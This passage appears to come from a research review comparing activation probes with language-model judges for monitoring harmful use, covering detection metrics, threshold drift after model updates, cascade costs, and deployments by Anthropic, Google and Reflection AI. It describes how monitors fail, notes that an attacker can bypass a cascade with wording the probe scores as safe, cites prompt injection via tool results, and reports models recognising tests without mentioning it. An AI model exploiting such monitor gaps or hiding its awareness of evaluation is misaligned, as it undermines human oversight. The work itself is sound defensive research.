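Finally, the same concepts should be tested at every layer and in several families of models. AxBench already nearly allows this. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 in each of the two Gemma models on the other model's concepts, in order to map directions between them. The same approach would work for the mean difference, the probe and SAE-A. Only the SAE feature chosen by its description would have to be left out, because its concept comes from one particular SAE.

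## Which metric should decide?

AUROC is the most common score in these comparisons, but it summarizes performance across every possible threshold, and a company that screens conversations uses only one. If harm is rare, that threshold has to flag very few harmless conversations. A detector with a higher AUROC than another can still catch fewer harmful conversations at that low false-positive rate.

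### What AUROC averages

The area under the curve of recall against false positive rate (FPR) equals the detector's average recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% get a hundredth of the weight in that average, while FPRs above 10%, which few services could tolerate, get nine-tenths.

Suppose detector A finds no positives until its FPR reaches 1% and then finds all of them. Its AUROC is 0.99. Detector B finds 90% of the positives with no false alarms but ranks the other 10% no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A has the higher AUROC, but B is far more useful if the FPR can be at most 0.5%.

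A small difference in AUROC can also hide a large difference in recall. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested detectors on the high-stakes conversations collected by McKenzie and colleagues. Adding a probe to a classifier that used only words raised the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957. At thresholds set to keep the FPR below 5%, adding the probe raised recall from 38% to 64%.

One advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't depend on the share of positives, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out, so its scores can be compared across datasets in which that share differs. It is also less noisy than a score based on a few extreme negatives, because it uses every pair of examples.

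### One harmful request in 10,000

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are right, which is 0.9%. This share is the detector's precision. With π as the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), r as recall and f as the FPR,

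precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On a test set that is half harmful, the same detector has a precision of 98.9%. At the low base rate, perfect recall would raise its precision only to 1.0%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

Published precision figures are hard to interpret without the base rate, which here is the share of cases that are harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe for medical risks with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, precision was 97%, but recall was only 12%. These figures imply that about 70% of the test cases were harmful. If 1 case in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.1%.

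### Metrics for a low false-alarm rate

| Metric | What it measures | Changes with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed FPR | Share of positives caught at the threshold that flags, say, 1% of negatives | No |
| Partial AUROC | Average recall over FPRs up to a limit such as 10%, usually rescaled | No |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Average precision over all levels of recall | Yes |
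| Calibration error | Average gap between predicted probabilities and the actual share of positives | Yes |

Recall at a fixed FPR is the easiest metric to interpret. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* argues that it can matter more than AUROC when the stakes are high and monitoring is costly. In the high-stakes study, the best probe caught 43% of the positives at an FPR of 1%, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues nevertheless describe the probe's AUROC as comparable to that of medium-sized models.

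Partial AUROC covers a range of low FPRs instead of a single one. If A is the area under the curve up to an FPR of α, the usual rescaling is

partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)].

Random guessing gives A = α²/2 and a score of 0.5, while perfect detection gives A = α and a score of 1.

Gao trained a detector to predict whether a model would refuse a request, maximising partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for a 10% FPR, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Full AUROC and recall at a chosen threshold can therefore disagree. The results don't show that the training method works, because a similar attempt for the 5% threshold reduced recall from 72% to 57% and Gao had already seen the test results.

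F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 if half the passages are positive, 0.62 if 1% are, and 0.02 if 1 in 10,000 are. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same base rate. This is also true of the area under the precision-recall curve, because random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate.

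### AxBench with 1% positives

AxBench's main test can't measure recall at an FPR of 1%, because each concept has only about 40 negatives and a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%. The F1 test adds 3,600 negatives, so one false alarm raises the FPR by less than 0.03 percentage points. This makes it AxBench's best evidence on low FPRs. The methods rank in largely the same order there as they do by AUROC, which suggests that the ranking doesn't reverse substantially at low FPRs.

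However, Wu and colleagues gave each method the threshold with the highest F1, which can inflate some methods' results more than others'. They don't mention choosing the thresholds on separate data. If they used the test passages, they could have picked whichever of thousands of cutoffs happened to work best for a method with finely graded scores, while the prompted judge had only two useful cutoffs. The threshold with the highest F1 may also be impractical, since F1 gives precision and recall equal weight regardless of how much harm a missed case or a false alarm does. And a base rate of 1% is still 100 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

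### A reversal on CyberSecEval

In one of the tests by Alfano and colleagues, the best method depends on the metric. Their probe had outperformed three language-model classifiers at locating harm in long conversations. They then tested all four on single requests from CyberSecEval, Meta's set of cybersecurity tests: 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless security requests. They kept the thresholds that had flagged at most 1% of harmless conversations in their validation data.

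| Detector | AUROC | Partial AUROC, FPR up to 10% | Recall at the 1% setting | Harmless requests flagged at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |

The probe has the highest AUROC but the lowest partial AUROC. With the usual rescaling, its partial AUROC corresponds to an average recall of 75% over FPRs up to 10%, compared with 77% to 80% for the classifiers. The probe also has the highest recall at the 1% setting, but it raised 15 false alarms there, compared with one or two for each classifier.

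Either lead could be due to chance. The probe is 0.005 ahead of GLM on AUROC, where each score has a standard error of about 0.004. Kimi is 0.010 ahead of the probe on partial AUROC, where the standard errors are 0.010 and 0.012. The errors are larger for partial AUROC because it covers only low FPRs, where few harmless requests affect the result.

When one detector is clearly better, the metric may not matter much. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared a detector of rule violations with a word-based baseline in 20 domains. The detector beat the baseline in 18 domains by AUROC, 15 by area under the precision-recall curve, 18 by false positive rate at 95% recall and 17 by recall at a 10% false positive rate.

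### Calibrated probabilities and stable thresholds

A detector is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the passages to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are positive. In a post about their study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that the high-stakes probes were poorly calibrated and consistently underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. They consider this acceptable for a first filter but not for decisions that affect users directly. Because of the poor calibration, they measured the probe's uncertainty by how close a score was to the median score instead of to 0.5.

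Poor calibration need not affect AUROC or recall at a fixed FPR. Halving every probability, for example, changes neither.

A well-calibrated detector can become miscalibrated on new text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the calibration error was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains. A change in base rate also causes miscalibration. If a detector calibrated on balanced data gives a passage a probability of 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

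A threshold's FPR stays stable as long as the distribution of scores for harmless passages doesn't change, even without calibrated probabilities or a known base rate. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of harmless passages. Suppose the company then updates the model, and the scores of all passages, harmful and harmless, rise by 1.3 standard deviations. AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags about 15% of harmless passages.

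Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the original model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

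The damage affected eight of nine comparisons in the first phase and three of nine in the second. The phases differed in the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Shire and Kim tested a simple remedy in all nine comparisons of the first phase. They ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and used the new scores to reset the threshold, which brought the FPR back to its target without new labels.

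### From one check to an alarm policy

False alarms add up over repeated checks of one task, just as they do over the chunks of a conversation. Suppose a detector checks a harmless task ten times, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, all ten stay silent with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401.

With 20 independent checks, each with a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 64%. To keep the rate for the whole task at 5% with ten checks, each check would need an FPR of about 0.5%. Real checks on the same task are rarely independent. With ten checks at 5% each, the rate for the task would be 5% if they all gave false alarms together and 50% if no two ever did. As Gao points out, the FPR per check can't determine the FPR per task when a test includes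 more than one check.

Certifying a limit on the FPR takes a minimum number of negatives. Suppose one sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent negatives and flags only what scores above it. The true FPR can exceed 5% only if all m negatives happened to miss the top 5% of the distribution. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^m. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

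0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

At least 59 negatives are therefore needed. The same formula gives 29 for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and nearly 30,000 for a 0.01% limit. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web browser, had only 23 independent negatives for setting thresholds. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but 23 negatives were too few to certify any threshold, even for a 10% limit.

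Having barely enough negatives also lowers recall, because the threshold has to be very strict. Gao had 69 negatives for setting thresholds on the high-stakes conversations, so meeting the 5% limit required setting the threshold at the highest negative score. The detector that combined words and activations then flagged only 0.7% of harmless test conversations, which helps explain why its recall was no higher than 64%.

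Even a certified threshold can fail if later cases differ from those used to set it. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the tool results an AI agent receives. Before the agent's next step, the detectors had to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. Gao ran every case ten times and counted it as detected if the detector flagged at least one of the unsafe attempts.

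A probe on the mean activation had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was far too strict for the test data, and a lower one would have caught more. At the threshold meant to give a 10% rate, it caught four of the 38, still with no false alarms.

Other detectors flagged too many safe attempts. At the 10% setting, a probe on the last token flagged 18.7% of them, and a text-based detector and a combination of the two each flagged 20%. A rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of only 0.2% if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the thresholds.

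An AUROC of 0.92 and zero detections conflict somewhat less than they seem to, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detections count whole cases. The test also had only 38 positive cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 in advance and labels the test as having too little data. Two more cases would hardly have changed the result, though. A detector that caught 8% of such cases would miss all 38 only about 4% of the time.

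### Putting a price on errors

For a detector in use, the metric that should decide is the expected cost of its errors at the threshold it will run with:

cost per request = π × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm.

If nobody knows how bad a missed detection is relative to a false positive, the best substitute for a metric that weights the two errors is recall at one or two low false positive rates (FPRs), with the threshold set on separate data and the actual FPR reported next to the recall. AUROC is better for testing whether activations contain any information about a concept.

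Kramár and colleagues use this approach for Gemini, with a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on hard negatives. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative importance of single errors depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

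The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which made one miss count as much as about 200 false alarms. They raised the weight to 5 because their detectors missed too many attacks, and they published both sets of results. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier came first, with a weighted error of 2.04%. With a weight of 1, it fell to eighth place at 1.32%, and a probe with rolling attention windows came first at 0.87%. Gemini's verdicts were the same both times, because it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, while the researchers reset the probes' thresholds to suit the new weights. The lower weight also put an ordinary attention probe in third place, even though it missed 92% of the attacks in long prompts.

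## Do probes or language-model classifiers catch harmful use better for their cost?

A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the probes under Google's final error weights, but it has to process every request, while a probe reuses activations that already exist. A company that screens millions of conversations therefore needs to know how much harmful use each method catches for the compute it takes. It can also combine the methods in a cascade, where a detector that takes little compute screens everything and passes only some cases to one that takes more.

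### The price of a second reading

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study by Anthropic, compare this with a probe. Gemma 3 4B, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token. A linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs two operations per entry of each activation. With 46 layers of 4,096 entries, as they count them, this comes to

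2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

The small classifier thus needs about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe. Kramár and colleagues put the ratio for Gemini at over 10,000, and McKenzie and colleagues put theirs at about a million. The exact ratio hardly matters, because in all three cases the probe needs negligible computation compared with the model it monitors.

Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second, smaller language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. Screening with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost. Self-assessment adds less because Claude reuses what it stored while processing the conversation.

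### How a cascade divides the work

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues use has two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. It refers everything in between to a judge, whose verdict is final. If r is the share of requests referred,

average cost = cost of probe + r × cost of judge.

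Suppose the judge costs 1 unit per request, the probe costs 0.0001, and the referral rate r is 8%. The average cost per request is 0.0001 + 0.08 = 0.0801, about a twelfth of what it would be if every request went to the judge. The judge accounts for nearly all of that cost, so a cheaper probe would save almost nothing, while halving the referral rate would almost halve the total. If the first stage were a language model a third as expensive as the judge, the average would be 0.333 + 0.08 = 0.413, and the cascade would save only a little over half.

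The effect on accuracy depends on where the probe puts harmful and harmless requests. Here is an invented example:

| Requests | Probe lets through | Probe refers to judge | Probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3% | 40% | 57% |
| Harmless | 91.99% | 8% | 0.01% |

If the judge flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones, the cascade's recall is 57% + 0.9 × 40% = 93%. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.01% + 0.005 × 8% = 0.05%. A judge that checked every request and flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones would raise ten times as many false alarms. So the cascade can be both cheaper and more accurate than the judge alone, if the two detectors make different mistakes. But a better judge can't recover the 3% of harmful requests that the probe lets through.

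### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on Llama 3.3 70B with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They finetuned some of these models on the synthetic data used to train the probes and only prompted others. Prompted models often refused to discuss the test passages, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prewritten continuations, one calling the passage high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes.

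Averaged over the six test datasets, the probe had a higher AUROC than the 1-billion-parameter models, both versions of Gemma 3 12B and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. The larger prompted models and a finetuned Llama 3.1 8B did better than the probe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe's recall was only 43%, lower than even the prompted Llama 3.1 8B's. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models are accurate enough to be used alone if a false alarm directly affects a user. They see a role for probes as first filters, where flagging 20% to 40% of harmless passages is acceptable because a second check follows.

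The probe needed few labelled examples from the target datasets to overtake the language models. McKenzie and colleagues report in their post that 32 examples raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. The language models didn't get these examples, so the result is clearer evidence that labels from the target datasets help than that probes are better.

Their cascade sent the passages with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. For a given amount of computation, this worked better than either detector alone. It helped even when the second detector was a finetuned Gemma 3 1B, which did worse than the probe by itself, so the two must have made different errors.

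The referral rule wouldn't work on ordinary traffic. The test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median score is that of a typical harmless conversation. The rule would then refer thousands of harmless conversations and leave the suspicious ones to the probe. A company would have to set thresholds near the top of the score range.

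### Anthropic's cheap monitors

In the earlier of the two Anthropic studies, from 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Their training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised with ciphers, translations and similar tricks, plus 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to attack other classifiers. The monitored model and the smaller models used as competing classifiers all belonged to the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

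The main metric was the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

| Monitor | Assumed cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean activation | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
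| Probe after an added question about biological harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The moving-average probe did at least as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size, with an assumed twentieth of the classifier's compute. The third row is a form of prompted probing. Its extra question didn't improve detection much here, so the plain probe performed better for the compute it used. Retraining the last layer gave the best single detector relative to compute. Some of the compute figures are illustrative because the main model's architecture is confidential.

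The researchers also tested each low-compute monitor as the first stage of a cascade, followed by a classifier the size of the main model. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. At some settings the cascade slightly outperformed the large classifier alone, because the first stage screened out more of the large classifier's false alarms than its correct detections.

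The human testers were trying to get past other classifiers, which guarded a different generation of Claude, and nobody attacked these monitors directly. An attacker facing a cascade only has to find wording that the probe scores as safe, because the cascade doesn't send those requests to the large classifier.

### A probe in production

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their cascades against that kind of attack. Their classifiers check the user's messages together with the reply, as Claude generates it, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Human testers tried to find a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

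The first cascade, which contained no probe, used a language model to screen every exchange and pass about 10% to a second model about three times as large. At those proportions, the first stage accounts for 77% of the compute (0.333 / (0.333 + 0.1) = 0.77). The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced, but a more efficient second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade.

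The researchers then tested a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the smaller of the two classifiers from the first cascade and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

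Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two language-model classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did. The researchers chose each combination's weights using the test attacks, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations, although equal weights were nearly the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Using the probe to select which exchanges to pass to the Haiku classifier was more robust than using the classifier alone and took a hundredth of the computation.

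The production system follows this design. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and refers those that score above a threshold. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the Haiku classifier at 0.45. During a month of trials on real traffic, the probe referred about 5.5% of exchanges.

| System | Cost, with the previous generation at 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
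|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe system costs about an eighth as much as the cascade of language models and a fortieth as much as the single classifier. The counts are too small to establish Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' claim that it is also the most robust of the four. At the rate found for the cascade, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one in the probe system is unsurprising. The probe system also refuses 120 to 140 more exchanges per million in real traffic than the two systems before it.

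### Gemini's probes and judges

Kramár and colleagues compared their cyberattack probes with three prompted versions of Gemini. The first column of numbers gives the weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Detector | Weighted error | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
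| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |

The selected probe, which averages token scores over short windows, came close to the two larger models and beat Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. Its results varied widely between kinds of attack, which the weighted error does not show. It missed the fewest known jailbreaks, many of which add text around a still recognisable harmful request. It did worst on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story, missing about twice as many as Flash.

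Because the two detectors have different weaknesses, they are well suited to a cascade. Sending Flash the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores reduced the weighted error below that of either detector alone. Sending more cases than the optimum made the results worse again. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every cost level.

Kramár and colleagues separately report that a cascade can achieve a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. This must be a different setting from the one that refers 8% of requests, which costs about a twelfth as much as Flash. A fiftieth would mean referring roughly 2% of requests, if those requests are of average length. The error bars on all these results are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for the lower error. Google has since deployed probes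 of this kind to monitor Gemini.

### Reflection AI's cyber probe

The most favourable result for probes comes from Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI (November 2026). Their Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam, the company's own model, and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. It has about 350,000 parameters and needs roughly 690,000 operations per token. Kimi K3, one of the three language models they compared it with, uses 104 billion parameters per token and needs about 300,000 times as much computation as the probe. Beam uses 23 billion parameters per token, so having Kimi K3 read a conversation once takes more than four times as much computation as Beam needs to process it.

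The test set contained 6,282 long conversations in which Beam or another model worked as an agent. The language-model classifiers scored each chunk of a conversation from 0 to 100 in a single call, following a written policy with 42 detailed questions. Each detector used thresholds at which it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in separate validation data.

| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
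|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe caught 20 percentage points more of the harmful chunks than Kimi K3, but it also flagged more of the harmless ones. A looser threshold explains at most part of this lead, because the probe's partial AUROC for false-positive rates up to 10% was 0.884, against 0.781 for Kimi K3. For whole conversations, the two were nearly tied at this setting. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80.2% of the harmful ones, GLM 73.3% and Kimi K3 64.9%. The probe's advantage is therefore larger for a system that intervenes while the model is working than for one that sends suspicious conversations to staff.

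Many of the probe's apparent false alarms may be correct. It flagged 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read the flagged chunks from the first group, many appeared harmful.

The language models raised fewer false alarms on ordinary programming work. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) at the 5% setting. DeepSeek flagged three, Kimi K3 one and GLM none. The language models judged each session as a whole, using thresholds set for whole sessions, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token. The language models also did better at low false-positive rates on the single requests from CyberSecEval.

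The probe caught most of the successful attacks in a replay test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, had used an automated attacker against Beam, and 8.27% of 15,507 attempts succeeded. The probe would have reduced that rate to 0.56%. The attacker tried to elicit 88 kinds of forbidden behaviour and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. With the probe, that number would have fallen to 16. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt.

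### A judge condensed into a probe

A language model labelled the chunks for this study by working through policy questions over several calls. If an answer was uncertain, the procedure moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers, and it left the chunk unlabelled if the two answers led to different verdicts. Alfano and colleagues point out that a probe trained on these labels can beat a language model that answers in a single call without being better than the labelling procedure. The probe approximates that procedure in less time and with less computation. Anthropic's January 2026 study similarly trained its probe on labels from a classifier finetuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

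This also makes the comparison with Kimi K3 uneven. The same procedure labelled the training and test data, so the probe could learn that procedure's patterns, including any mistakes, from a million examples. Kimi K3 had only the written policy. A language model finetuned on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, and Martin and Roger's experiments suggest that such training can help a great deal. The 20-point gap therefore reflects both reading activations and training on a million labels, and the study doesn't show how much each contributes.

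The distinction may matter less to a company choosing between the available options, because a finetuned language model would still have to process every conversation, while the probe achieves much of the slow judge's accuracy with almost no computation.

### What monitoring costs on real hardware

Counting operations leaves out the time spent moving activations and waiting for scores. Alfano and colleagues measured this on a system that ran Beam on four GPUs and held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the GPUs, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second than without the probe, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

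Running the probe on its own fifth GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%. But the five GPUs together then produced slightly less than four would without a probe, so output per GPU was about 20% lower. Running the probe on the model's GPUs is therefore more efficient, unless the extra GPU can serve several copies of the model. Even a 4.8% loss is far below the 25% that Anthropic reported for a separate classifier, although the two figures come from different systems.

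Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a similar system for Kimi K3 in October 2026. Alfano and colleagues say that Goodfire didn't release the code openly, whereas they provide instructions for adding their own probe to two widely used programs for running language models.

### Labels and changes of policy

Labelling training data is expensive, but a large service recovers the cost quickly. Alfano and colleagues had 52,387 training conversations labelled chunk by chunk. If labelling took ten model calls per chunk, and a live judge made one call per chunk at the same price per call, labelling would cost as much as having the judge monitor about 524,000 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would spend that much on a judge in about half a day. A service with a thousand a day would take almost a year and a half, and would probably do better to use the judge.

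A prompted language-model judge has an advantage over a probe if the policy changes often. A company that decides to permit a certain kind of security testing can add a sentence to the judge's prompt, check the results and use it the same day. A probe's weights encode the old policy, so the company has to relabel the affected conversations and retrain the probe. Alfano and colleagues say their probe is tied to one policy and one model, and they hope to develop probes that users can instruct in words. A finetuned language model has much the same problem, because its training can override a new instruction.

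A cascade can adapt to a more permissive policy more easily than to a stricter one. If the judge makes the final decision on every request the probe refers, it can apply the more permissive policy to those requests. A stricter policy is harder to introduce because the probe may let through newly forbidden requests without referring them to the judge.

### When the monitored model changes

A probe depends on how the monitored model represents a concept, whereas a language-model judge reads text, so updating the monitored model doesn't affect how the judge works. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in up to twelve ways and applied the original probes to the new activations,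 for 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | Share of cases where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Share where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Finetuning with small added weights (LoRA) | 43% | 14% |
| The same, on a model stored at lower precision | 54% | 14% |

The damage depended heavily on the concept. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, but in 8% for requests the model should refuse. The losses were larger at a strict threshold. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, while the median recall at an FPR of 1% fell by 12 percentage points.

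Shire and Kim found almost no change in AUROC after public model updates, whereas Duan finetuned models specially for the study, training some of them on refusals or personal information. It is therefore uncertain how often a company's own updates would damage a probe as badly as Duan's finetuning did.

Repairing the probe usually takes little work, because the labels remain valid. The company can run its labelled conversations through the new model and retrain the probe on the new activations. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a method that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations.

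The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although the standard was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. For personal information, the concept with the most damage, the map restored 92% to 102% of the lost AUROC. After a repair, the company should still reset the probe's threshold.

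## Do activations show concepts that a model does not or cannot report?

The probes that screen for harmful use save computation, but a careful reader could find most of what they detect by reading the text. A model may also recognise something without mentioning it, deny it when asked, or report it wrongly, and its activations could still show the concept. That advantage would remain even if prompting needed no computation and scored just as well. Some models, such as the protein-structure model from the SAE experiments, can't answer questions at all.

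A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes recent tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test situations as tests, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only unprompted mentions would have suggested that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

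AxBench can't show whether activations reveal concepts that a model does not or cannot report, because GPT-4o mini writes the concept into every positive passage. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that if the text alone determines whether a concept is present, the activations contain no more information about it than the text does. A probe can still beat a judge on such a test, but only by making better use of information that both have.

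### The information ceiling

A more general argument suggests that activations never contain anything extra. A model computes its activations from its input and its weights. Call everything an observer can see O, and the activations A = f(O), where f is the model's computation. Any detector g that uses activations is then also a detector that uses the input:

g(A) = g(f(O)).

An observer with the full input and the weights can run the model, obtain the same activations and apply the same detector. Gao calls this the information ceiling and writes it as I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that the activations A add no information about the label Y once the observer's information O is known.

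Real monitors usually have less information than this ideal observer. Some don't have the weights, which matters because the same sentence can be true when one model writes it and false when another does. Denamganaï points out that activations carry information about the weights that may not appear in the transcript, such as a tendency from finetuning. Other monitors see only part of the input, for example because a developer withholds the system prompt.

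Activations can make information easier to use without adding any. A monitor with the full input and the weights may still lack the computing power to use them. For example, a harmful request written in cipher contains everything needed to classify it, but a classifier that counts words can't decipher it. If the monitored model has already deciphered the request, one dot product with its activations may be enough to classify it.

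### Comparisons with a text-only monitor

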